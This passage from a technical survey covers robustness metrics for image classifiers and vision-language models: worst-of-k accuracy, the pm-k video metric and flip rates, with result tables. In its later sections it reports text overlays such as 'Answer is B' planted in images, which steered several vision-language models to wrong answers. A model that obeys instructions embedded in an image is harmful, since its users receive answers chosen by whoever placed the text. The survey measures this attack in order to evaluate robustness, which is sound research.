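The n draws must be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to papers that apply the formula to the test cases for a single program as if they were separate attempts. The equivalent mistake for images would be to treat 75 fixed types of damage as 75 random draws from all the ways a photo can be damaged. For a fixed list, C(c, k)/C(n, k) is the exact chance of passing all k different variants chosen at random from that list, but the result doesn't extend to variants outside the list.

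### How precise is the score?

Each image counts as one success or failure, so with N images the standard error of a worst-of-k score s is √(s(1 − s)/N). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for any test with right-or-wrong scores. A 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the three-group example with 1,000 images, the worst-of-10 score is 74.5% with a standard error of 1.4 points.

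The standard error of average-case accuracy must account for the fact that variants of the same image tend to succeed or fail together. In the example, ten variants of each of 1,000 images make 10,000 results. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of 0.31 points, but the correct figure is 0.67. Miller shows how to correct for such groups. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

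Extra draws help only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of average accuracy into two parts. With m draws for each of N images, it is

(variance of p between images + average of p(1 − p)/m) / N.

More draws per image reduce only the part of the error that comes from the random draws. In the example, the standard error of average accuracy falls from 0.97 points with one draw per image to 0.67 with ten, but more draws cannot bring it below 0.62. For the worst-of-10 score, using many more draws and the unbiased estimate can reduce the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.2 at best, whereas using four times as many images would halve it.

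All this assumes that the images are a random sample and that the tester wants to generalize to similar images. If the tester cares only about these 1,000 images, the first part of the variance no longer applies, and more draws can make the error as small as the tester likes. Milletarì and Kundu add that repeated runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, and the same is true of images.

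The usual formula for the standard error can be badly wrong for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred items. Strict scores are especially prone to this problem because they are often close to zero. If a classifier fails on all 100 images in a test set, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true score could be as high as 3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this error.

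When two models are tested on the same images, Miller recommends working with the difference on each image. The same images tend to be hard for both models, which makes the difference more precise than the two separate scores suggest. On CIFAR-10, the standard classifier of Engstrom and colleagues led the one trained against pixel noise by 0.75 points on worst-of-10. With 10,000 test images, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.1 points if the two models' results are uncorrelated and about 0.8 if their correlation is 0.5, so the gap is too small to rank the models. Their gaps on random variants (2.6 points) and on the grid (3.2 points, in the opposite direction) are well outside the margin, so the choice of test images does not explain the reversal between those two metrics.

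Scores also vary when the same network is trained again, and intervals computed over images don't include this variation. Yang and colleagues trained each of their models five times. For the standard CIFAR-10 model, their standard errors imply a standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points for grid accuracy, compared with 0.4 for clean accuracy. If each model was trained only once, a difference of one or two points in a strict score may therefore be weak evidence about a training method.

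### When the draws are not independent

The (1 − p)^k formula can be far off if the variants resemble each other. Suppose a classifier fails on a photo only when the rotation falls within a particular six-degree window, and the test allows 60 degrees in total, so p is 0.1. Ten independent draws all miss the window 35% of the time. Ten angles bunched within one degree of each other, at a random place in the range, all miss it about 88% of the time, close to the 90% for a single draw. If the ten angles are spaced six degrees apart, at least one always falls in the window.

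If some of the k perturbed versions of an image are near-copies of each other, the test covers fewer than k distinct cases and the score comes out too high. If all k are identical, worst-of-k accuracy equals average-case accuracy for any k. An evenly spaced grid avoids near-copies, so it finds wide regions of failure more reliably than the same number of random draws.

But once the grid is finer than most of these regions, adding more grid points lowers accuracy only slightly. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of variants from 775 to 7,500, the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

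A tester can save effort by drawing ten rotations once and using them for every image, rather than drawing them independently for each image. The expected score stays the same, but one unusually difficult angle now affects the whole test set, so the standard error over images underestimates how much the score varies between runs.

### Why scores with different k or ranges are not comparable

In the three-group example, the same classifier scores 74.5% with 10 draws and 54.0% with 100. Converting one score into the other requires information about how p varies between images. A model with a worst-of-10 score of 74.5% could have a worst-of-100 score anywhere from about 5%, if all images have the same p, to 74.5%, if every image has a p of 0 or 1. Two models with equal scores at k = 10 can therefore have very different scores at k = 100, and a model that scores higher than another at k = 10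 can score lower at k = 100.

The score depends just as much on the range of perturbations. In Barbany Mayor's tests with ten draws, standard MNIST classifiers scored 27.19% under rotations and shifts, while classifiers trained the same way scored 0.16% when shearing and changes of scale were added.

A wider range can also raise worst-of-k accuracy, even though adding variants to the set can never raise worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets a photo wrong only between 10 and 15 degrees of rotation. If the test allows 15 degrees either way, p is 1/6 and the photo passes ten draws 16% of the time. If the test allows 30 degrees either way, p is 1/12 and the photo passes 42% of the time, because more of the draws land on angles the classifier gets right.

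Results are easier to compare when testers publish n and c for every image, along with the range and distribution of the draws. Other researchers can then calculate worst-of-k for any k up to n and compare two models at the same k.

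## The worst frame in a video clip: the pm-k metric

Software can rotate and shift a photograph, but video also captures turning objects, changing light and camera shake. Because video records many frames a second, the frames just before and after any given frame are natural variants of it. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) applied the worst-of-k idea to these frames. In its test, a classifier passes a clip only if it recognises the object in every frame around a chosen one.

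### Building the two test sets

The clips come from two existing video collections. ImageNet-Vid covers 30 kinds of object and has labels for every frame, while Youtube-BB covers 22 and has labels for one frame per second. From each video, Shankar and colleagues took one randomly chosen frame, the anchor, and up to ten frames on each side of it.

Neighbouring frames can look quite different if the camera or the object moves fast. Four expert annotators therefore compared each neighbour with its anchor, 71,660 pairs in all. They rejected a pair if the label was wrong, if the motion, background or blur changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, because people who look at a whole sequence can miss large changes. They then reviewed the doubtful pairs together and kept only those that a strict majority found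 similar. They also added missing labels to 41% of the Youtube-BB anchors they accepted.

This left 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 of them and YTBB-Robust has 2,030.

### The formula, and how it differs from random draws

The name pm-k stands for "plus or minus k". Let Nₖ(aᵢ) be the set of accepted frames at most k frames away from anchor aᵢ, and let L be 1 if the classifier f gets a frame wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With n anchors and labels yᵢ,

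pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ), with the maximum over all frames b in Nₖ(aᵢ).

A single wrong frame makes the maximum 1, so the formula gives the share of clips without any error. At k = 0, pm-0 is ordinary accuracy on the anchors. The accuracy drop is pm-0 minus pm-10. If a frame has several correct labels, predicting any of them counts as correct.

The ten in pm-10 is a distance in frames, rather than a number of random draws as in worst-of-10. The test uses all the frames within that distance, up to 21, so a second run of the same model gives exactly the same score. This makes pm-k a measure of worst-case accuracy over a short, fixed list of variants. The formula (1 − p)^k does not apply, because neighbouring frames are not independent draws. The best fine-tuned model on ImageNet-Vid-Robust passed 70% of the clips. With an independent 84.8% chance of being right on each of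 21 frames, it would have passed 3%.

The sets also differ in size and duration. An anchor near the start or end of a video has fewer neighbours, which makes its clip easier to pass. Frame rates in ImageNet-Vid range from 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames can last from 0.17 to 1.1 seconds. However, 89% of clips run at 25, 29 or 30 frames per second, so ten frames usually last 0.33 to 0.4 seconds.

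### How much accuracy the classifiers lost

Shankar and colleagues tested more than 45 classifiers. Most had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which the researchers mapped onto the broader classes of the video collections. They also fine-tuned several networks (trained them further) on frames from the video collections. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the drop in percentage points in parentheses.

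| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor → worst frame | YTBB-Robust: anchor → worst frame |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5 → 52.5 (15.0) | 57.0 → 43.8 (13.2) |
| ResNet-50, also trained on JPEG-compressed images | 68.8 → 53.2 (15.6) | 62.3 → 45.7 (16.6) |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained on pixel noise | 54.3 → 40.8 (13.5) | 53.6 → 43.2 (10.4) |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 → 65.7 (15.1) | 91.4 → 82.0 (9.4) |
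| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8 → 70.2 (14.6) | 92.9 → 84.7 (8.2) |

The paper reports median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust, but the medians in its full results are about 17 and 15. The 10-point figure is too low for a typical model, since only two of the roughly 60 models on the YTBB list lose less than 10 points.

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on video raised its anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by 13 points but did not change the drop from anchor to pm-k accuracy. On YTBB-Robust, it raised anchor accuracy by 34 points and reduced the drop by about four. The fine-tuned ResNet-152 lost accuracy across many classes, not just a few difficult ones, with a median drop per class of 14.0 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

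Across all the models, pm-10 accuracy rises roughly linearly with anchor accuracy, so the two metrics mostly rank models alike. One exception is NASNet-Mobile, a small network for phones. It beats the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the anchor frames of both test sets, by 1.3 and 4.4 points, but trails it on the worst frames by 4.1 and 0.8 points. Each ImageNet-Vid-Robust score has a 95% margin of error of about three points, so the evidence for any one reversal of this size is modest.

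Object detectors, which must also draw a box around the object, had similar trouble. Mean average precision, the usual score for this task, fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points for three detectors. Finding the box without naming the object was easier, but that score still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points.

### A similar test with a loss of three points

In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) had also tested classifiers on neighbouring frames from Youtube-BB. They took five frames on each side of an anchor at 15 frames per second, which covers about the same third of a second in each direction. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in that study lost only about 3%.

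Gu and colleagues measured conditional accuracy: among the anchors that a model gets right, the share for which it is also right on a frame a given distance away. This measure counts only losses, where the model is right on the anchor and wrong on the other frame. Plain accuracy also counts gains, where the reverse happens. Because a neighbouring frame is no harder than the anchor on average, gains and losses cancel, and plain accuracy is about the same on anchors and neighbouring frames.

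Conditional accuracy differs from pm-k in that it leaves out clips with a wrong anchor and is calculated separately for each distance. Suppose a model gets all 100 anchors in a test right and fails on three clips at each of the 20 neighbouring positions. Conditional accuracy is then 97% at every distance. pm-10 is also 97% if the same three clips fail at every position, but it drops to 40% if no clip fails more than once.

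The data differed too. Gu and colleagues describe no human check of the frames, whereas Shankar and colleagues removed the bad ones. This difference can't explain why the loss was smaller in Gu and colleagues' earlier study, because bad frames add errors and should have made it larger.

Shankar and colleagues also scored their fine-tuned ResNet-152 on Youtube-BB clips before any human review. It got 88.1% of the anchors right and passed 78.1% of the clips, a drop of 10 points. The fine-tuned models of Gu and colleagues had anchor accuracies between 83.9% and 88.7%. Both tests used unreviewed clips from the same video source, with similar time spans and anchor accuracies, but the loss is about 3 under the metric of Gu and colleagues and 10 under pm-k. Conditioning on a correct anchor doesn't explain the gap, since it turns the 10 points into 11.4%. Most of the difference must come from counting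 an error at any distance from the anchor instead of at one distance. In an appendix, Shankar and colleagues also computed the conditional metric on their own reviewed frames, which removes the difference in data, and they too name the metric as the main reason for the gap.

A loss of 11.4% is also much closer to 3% than to the 60% in the example with different clips, so the errors at different distances occur mostly in the same clips.

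Gu and colleagues still got useful results with the lenient metric. Across 24 models, robustness to neighbouring frames correlated closely with robustness to small shifts (0.97) and to changes in saturation (0.96) and hue (0.95), but much less with robustness to Gaussian noise (0.65). A tester without suitable videos could use small shifts instead. None of the training methods they tried helped every type of network, and the gains they report for particular networks were around one point.

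Frames 66 milliseconds apart also differed by far more than the usual limits for adversarial pixel noise. The largest change in any pixel value averaged 213 on a scale of 255, compared with a typical limit of 16. Fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs in which a model went from right to wrong were within that limit.

### Could bad labels explain the drop?

One wrong label is enough to fail a clip, so a sceptic could argue that most pm-k failures come from labelling mistakes and frames in which nobody could recognise the object.

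A labelling mistake increases the drop when the label fits the anchor but not some of its neighbours, for example because the object has left the picture. If the label is wrong for the entire clip, a good model fails on both the anchor and the worst frame, which lowers both scores but not the difference between them.

The scores of the fine-tuned ResNet-152 before and after the review give an idea of the size of the problem:

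| Test set | Anchor | Worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid, before review | 80.3 | 64.1 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid, after review | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| Youtube-BB, before review | 88.1 | 78.1 | 10.0 |
| Youtube-BB, after review | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |

The paper reports drops of 14.4 and 8.9 points after review, which do not match the accuracies it gives. On either set of figures, the review reduced each drop by between one and two points, and most of the drop remained. Both accuracies rose by more than four points, so bad labels and bad frames distorted the scores more than the difference between them.

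The annotators may have missed some bad frames, and a small number would be enough to matter under a strict metric. Clips in ImageNet-Vid-Robust average 19 frames. If 1% of frames were still unusable and scattered at random, about 17% of clips would contain at least one, which is enough to produce the whole remaining drop.

This is unlikely for two reasons. First, blur or an obstruction usually lasts for several frames, so the bad frames would be concentrated in fewer clips. Second, although most of the frames rejected in the review disappeared along with their anchors, the average number of frames per anchor also fell, from 19.8 to 19.0. The annotators removed about 4% of the frames from the clips they kept, presumably the worst ones, and the drop shrank by less than two points. A smaller number of overlooked frames is unlikely to account for the remaining 14 points.

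### The same hard frames for every model

pm-k chooses the worst frame separately for each model. Shankar and colleagues also built a fixed test, using for each clip the neighbouring frame that the largest number of their models got wrong. Accuracy again fell substantially for the models, but by less than under pm-10. The fixed frame is one of the frames that pm-10 covers, so a model that fails on it fails under pm-10 too, and the fixed test can never give the lower score.

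The gap between the two tests is further evidence against the labelling objection. Nearly every model fails on a frame with a wrong label or an unrecognisable object, so such frames tend to end up in the fixed set. If a model passes the fixed frame but fails on another frame in the same clip, at least as many models classified that other frame correctly as the fixed one, so its label is probably correct. The additional drop under pm-10 therefore comes mostly from failures specific to individual models.

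A fixed set is convenient because every model is tested on the same images and the tester only has to compute ordinary accuracy. However, the set depends on the models used to select the frames, so it can miss the weaknesses of a new model that fails on different frames.

### Video compression and frame rate

Video files store some frames in full (i-frames), and the decoder rebuilds the others from earlier frames (p-frames) or from both earlier and later ones (b-frames). If rebuilt frames are of lower quality, pm-k may be selecting frames damaged by compression. Shankar and colleagues tested the fine-tuned ResNet-152 again on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, leaving out one frame type at a time.

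| Frames used | Anchors | Anchor accuracy | Worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| No i-frames | 1,104 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 14.4 |
| No p-frames | 415 | 83.9 | 73.7 | 10.2 |
| No b-frames | 699 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 12.2 |

They conclude that differences in frame quality are not a significant cause of the drop. The drop is more than four points smaller without p-frames, which leaves some doubt. But only 415 anchors remain in that test, so the worst-frame score has a 95% margin of error of about four points, and any clip is easier to pass with fewer frames. Compression may contribute a little, but a drop of ten points remains without p-frames. Training on images with added noise, blur or JPEG compression did not substantially reduce the drop either.

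Frame rate made no consistent difference. The drop was 14.0 points for videos at 25 frames per second, 12.8 at 29 and 16.6 at 30. If the drop depended mainly on the time between frames, it should have been largest at 25 frames per second, where ten frames last longest.

### Later scores

In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues used both test sets in a study of 204 ImageNet models, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They fitted a line that predicts pm-10 accuracy from pm-0 accuracy for ordinary models, and looked for models above it. Most methods meant to make models robust did not lift them above the line. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above it on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, even though changes between frames are much larger than the pixel noise used in their training. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy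 on the anchors. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the pm-10 accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-50 models was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same network without adversarial training.

Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million of Google's images as well as ImageNet, was both accurate and clearly above the line.

A year later came CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. It can classify pictures without training on a particular list of labels, by finding the class name that fits best. This is called zero-shot use. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, gives these scores:

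| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: pm-0 → pm-10 | YTBB-Robust: pm-0 → pm-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FixResNeXt-101, first trained on Instagram photos | 85.8 → 72.2 (13.6) | 68.9 → 57.7 (11.2) |
| Noisy Student | 88.0 → 82.1 (5.9) | 67.7 → 63.5 (4.2) |
| CLIP with a last layer trained on ImageNet | 89.1 → 77.2 (11.9) | 68.7 → 63.1 (5.6) |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3 → 89.2 (6.1) | 95.2 → 88.5 (6.7) |

The best models of 2020 and 2021 cut the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from around 15 points to about six, so the larger drop is not inherent in the test. Zero-shot CLIP has by far the highest scores, but Noisy Student has slightly smaller drops on both test sets. CLIP with the ImageNet layer leads Noisy Student by about one point on the anchors of ImageNet-Vid-Robust but trails it by almost five on the worst frames, so the metric also changes their ranking.

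CLIP's large lead on YTBB-Robust comes from the zero-shot version being given the names of the test's own classes, rather than from greater robustness. The other three models in the table know only ImageNet's classes, which have no general label for a person, so the tester has to accept "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" as correct for a person. When CLIP uses the ImageNet layer, its accuracy on the anchor frames drops by more than 26 points.

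In the 2021 conference version of *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues added the zero-shot CLIP scores and tried training directly on the worst frame. For each training frame, they used the neighbouring frame with the highest loss. The drop of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust shrank to 6.4 points, about the same as CLIP's, but only because the model had become much less accurate. It got 36.2% of the anchors right and passed 29.8% of the clips, compared with 80.8% and 65.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

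Training on video doesn't guarantee a small drop either. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 called VITO on unlabelled clips chosen to match ImageNet's classes. VITO scored 70.6% on the anchors and 57.2% on the worst frames, compared with 67.7% and 52.4% for a network trained on labelled ImageNet images. Two earlier models trained on video, VIVI and CycleCon, each lost more than 20 points. The anchor is a random frame and pm-10 covers all distances in time, so VITO's 13-point drop doesn't show how its accuracy declines over time. The paper incorrectly describes the anchor as the cleanest frame and pm-10 as accuracy at the greatest distance.

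Some papers report a less strict number, the average of pm-0 and pm-10. The CLIP paper does this in its main comparison, and so does *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024). For zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the average is 92.3%, which does not show that the two scores differ by six points.

pm-k scores for models from 2025 and 2026 appear to be scarce, so it is unclear how far the drop has shrunk since CLIP. Recent work on flickering predictions can use other measures. *Instant Video Models* (2025), for example, defines stability by the average difference between a model's outputs on adjacent frames. Like other consistency scores, it ignores whether the answers are right, and one bad frame in a long clip hardly affects it, so a stability score cannot be converted into pm-k accuracy.

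## Average flip rate and any-flip rate

A tester can also ignore the correct labels and check only whether the model's prediction changes when the image changes slightly. Consistency is the share of variants that get the same prediction as the original image, and the average flip rate is one minus consistency. The any-flip rate is the share of images whose prediction changes on at least one tested variant.

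For n images with m variants each, let d(i, j) be 1 if the prediction on variant j of image i differs from the prediction on the original, and 0 if it is the same. Then

average flip rate = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)

any-flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ d(i, j).

The any-flip rate is at least as high as the average flip rate and at most m times as high. With one variant per image, the two are equal.

Earlier studies made slightly different comparisons. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, applied the same one-pixel shift to every image and measured how often the top prediction changed. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, compared two randomly shifted copies of an image with each other instead of with the original. If a classifier keeps its original answer on 90% of a photo's variants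 and gives one other answer on the rest, its consistency with the original is 90%, but two random variants get the same answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

### Why consistency needs accuracy beside it

A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that requiring perfect consistency around every possible input can lead to such a classifier. If a chain of small changes connects any two images, and no small change may alter the label, then all images get the same label.

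Real models show a milder version of the problem. Wani and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The smallest, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, had both the lowest any-flip rate, 19.9%, and the lowest accuracy, 33.0%.

A classifier is right on the original and every variant exactly when it is right on the original and never flips. The strict score is therefore at least clean accuracy minus the any-flip rate, and at most clean accuracy. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) report both consistency and strict accuracy for XCiT classifiers on ImageNet. They used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The strict test covered all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. One version of the network uses adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), so whole-pixel cyclic shifts do not change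 its output.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Right on all 169 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 50.9 |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4 | 100.0 | 68.4 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 70.9 |

XCiT-Small changes its prediction on 8.6% of random shifts, while the APS network never does. Yet XCiT-Small classifies more photos correctly on every shift, because its clean accuracy is much higher. The APS guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, and the network's consistency falls to 87.5% with half-pixel shifts.

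### Moving the camera by a few pixels

When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other, so cyclic shifts don't occur in photography. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this camera movement by resizing each photo to 256 by 256 pixels, cropping a 224-pixel square, and moving the crop by a few pixels. They drew 1,000 ImageNet photos at random from those in which the object stays inside every possible crop, so a missing object cannot explain a changed prediction.

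They compared standard networks such as ResNet-50 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures; DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images; and AFC, whose design makes it immune to cyclic shifts. In the table, which gives percentages, "worst shift" means the share of photos with the same result on every allowed shift, so for labels it is one minus the any-flip rate.

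| Model | Clean accuracy | Label, average over shifts up to 9 pixels | Label, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour, worst shift of 1 pixel | Nearest neighbour, worst shift up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 91.60 | 69.78 | 46.33 | 10.39 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 | 90.54 | 65.25 | 57.01 | 22.22 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 95.87 | 84.16 | 62.42 | 26.91 |
| AFC | 74.91 | 96.57 | 87.67 | 89.77 | 55.01 |

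DINOv2 changes its label on 4% of random shifts, but 16% of the photos have at least one shift that changes it. For OpenCLIP the figures are 9% and 35%. The gap between the two models is about 5 points in average flip rate and 19 points in any-flip rate.

The flips are concentrated in certain photos. Moving the square by up to nine pixels in each direction gives 360 shifted versions. If every photo had an independent 4% chance of flipping on each one, almost every photo would flip at least once. Dividing DINOv2's average flip rate by its any-flip rate shows that photos that flip at all do so on about a quarter of the shifts on average. The result is nearly the same for OpenCLIP and ResNet-50.

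AFC keeps its label more often than DINOv2, but its clean accuracy is nine points lower. Strict accuracy can be no higher than clean accuracy and no lower than clean accuracy minus the any-flip rate, which puts it between 68% and 84% for DINOv2 and between 63% and 75% for AFC. These ranges overlap, so the separate scores don't show which model gets more photos right on every shift. To find out, a tester would have to count the photos for which each model's label is both correct and stable.

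### Stable labels, unstable representations

Before assigning a label, a network turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often use the embeddings of models such as DINOv2 for other tasks, so Shifman and Weiss also tested whether the embedding stays the same after a shift. They searched 1,300 other images of the same class for the nearest neighbour, the one with the most similar embedding, and checked whether the shift changed which image was nearest.

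All the models are much less stable by this measure. With DINOv2, a one-pixel shift can change the nearest neighbour for 38% of the photos but the label for only 6.5%. The nearest neighbour stays the same under all shifts of up to nine pixels for 27% of the photos.

The test is demanding because all the candidates belong to one class and several may be almost equally close. A tiny change in the embedding can swap the top two matches. In Shifman and Weiss's examples, the top match alternates between a few images that all resemble the original. The low scores therefore matter most for applications such as image search that need the exact match, and less for those that need only the general content.

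### Making the classifier look at the same crop

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. It scores every 140-pixel square inside the 224-pixel picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring square to the classifier. If the camera moves by a pixel, the same square usually still scores highest, so the classifier receives the same pixels. The formula doesn't have to find the object. A filter made of random numbers worked about as well as one that responds to blobs of a certain size.

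The guarantee follows from counting positions. A 140-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel picture in 85 positions along each axis. If the picture can move by up to Δ pixels either way, 85 + 2Δ positions come into play, of which 85 − 2Δ lie inside the picture however it moves. If the best square is equally likely to be anywhere, the label stays the same under every shift with a probability of at least

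((85 − 2Δ) / (85 + 2Δ))².

This is 91% for one pixel and 42% for nine. The measured scores are higher, because a good classifier often gives two different squares the same label.

The chosen square contains only 39% of the picture, so accuracy falls. The table shows the version with the blob filter. ConvNeXt-L is a large network trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Same label on worst shift of 1 pixel | Same label on worst shift up to 9 pixels |
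|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11 → 82.43 | 93.45 → 98.78 | 84.16 → 89.45 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 → 65.75 | 85.37 → 97.79 | 65.25 → 83.20 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 → 78.93 | 94.35 → 98.50 | 85.65 → 87.36 |

Shifman and Weiss put the loss of accuracy at about one percentage point, which is roughly right for DINOv2 but not for ConvNeXt-L or OpenCLIP. ConvNeXt-L loses 4.5 points of accuracy and, at nine pixels, gains less than two points of stability. The tradeoff looks much better for OpenCLIP. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the program can choose a full 224-pixel square from a larger picture.

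### Flips in vision-language models

Wani and colleagues call the average flip rate "instance flip rate" and the any-flip rate "image vulnerability". Their main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on the SEEDBench question set. Each of four runs used 3,500 images, and they took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the answers involved no random sampling. The model answered 61.7% of the questions correctly on unaltered images. Across all alterations, the answer changed in 7.9% of individual trials, but 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer.

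The 37.6% any-flip rate includes trials with text written across the picture, such as "Answer is B", which always named an option the model had not chosen. These overlays flipped 19.2% of trials, compared with 6.4% for random strings of the same size and 4.3% for empty boxes. Most of the effect therefore comes from the meaning of the words, not from the part of the picture they cover. Such text is an attempt to steer the model, so the 37.6% is hard to interpret as a measure of sensitivity to harmless changes. Without any overlays, the any-flip rate would be between 16.9%, the highest rate for a single geometric alteration, and 37.6%.

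Text overlays can account for most of a pooled any-flip rate. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested nearly the same alterations on two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Horizontal shifts changed the answer at least once for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. The any-flip rates for all alterations pooled were 93% and 49%, and text overlays alone produced rates of 92% and 41%.

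### Gains and losses that cancel

The changes for horizontal shifts, given in the opening comparison of accuracy and consistency, nearly cancel. The full counts for Qwen3-VL-2B show that accuracy tracks flips poorly in general.

| Alteration | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | 694 | 618 | −0.3 |
| Padding or cropping | 725 | 642 | −0.3 |
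| Scaling | 95 | 106 | +0.3 |
| Scaling with padding | 232 | 181 | −0.7 |
| Rotation | 390 | 262 | −1.8 |
| Text suggesting an answer | 685 | 881 | +1.9 |

Horizontal shifts lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.3 points over 27,944 trials, although they turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right in 4.7% of trials. The flip rate was 6.2%, so in roughly 400 more trials the shift replaced one wrong answer with another.

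Text overlays caused the most flips and raised accuracy by almost two points. This resulted from how Wani and colleagues chose the text. When the model was right on the original image, every overlay named a wrong option, but when it was wrong, one of the three overlays usually named the correct option. A tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the overlays help.

Some flips may be correct, since tilting a picture by 30 degrees can change the right answer to a question about what is on the left. Wani and colleagues therefore also tested alterations that leave every object in place, using 100 images from another question set. Blur changed 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4%, about as many as the geometric alterations did. Changes in brightness and contrast changed at most 1.8%.

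Flips are also more common where the model is less reliable. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those on which its answer stayed the same under every visual alteration. These stable questions made up 71% of the total, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the unstable ones. The model was both correct and stable on about 62% of all questions (88% of 71%). This is its strict accuracy, which neither accuracy nor the any-flip rate gives by itself.

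### Different numbers of variants

The any-flip rate can only rise as the tester adds variants, just as worst-of-k accuracy can only fall. Wani and colleagues used eight variants for some alterations and one for another. The numbers below follow from their list of settings and trial counts.

| Alteration | Variants per image | Average flip rate, % | Any-flip rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | 8 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
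| Padding or cropping | 8 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Scaling | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Scaling with padding | 2 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| Text suggesting an answer | up to 3 | 19.2 | 23.9 |

Horizontal shifts flip fewer trials than scaling, but more than twice as many images. Scaling has only one variant, a reduction to 90% of the original size, so its two rates are equal. Shifts give each image eight chances to flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with shifts flipping 6% of trials and 17% of images, and scaling flipping 8% of both.

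Unequal numbers of variants also hide how disruptive rotation is. Its any-flip rate is almost the same as that of horizontal shifts, but with two variants instead of eight. Two randomly chosen shifts would flip at most 12.4% of images, twice their average flip rate, so rotation would be clearly worse than shifting if each had two variants.

Even equal numbers of variants can mislead if the variants resemble each other. The empty boxes flipped 4.3% of trials and 4.4% of images. These rates could hardly be so close unless the boxes for each image were nearly identical, so they amounted to little more than one variant per image.

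Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested every model on 15 versions of each picture, each with a slight random change in exposure. They counted the pictures for which at least one version changed the model's answer. The test used the physics questions from M3CoT, a question set that requires several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Any-flip rate over 15 draws, % |
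|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8 | 62.4 |

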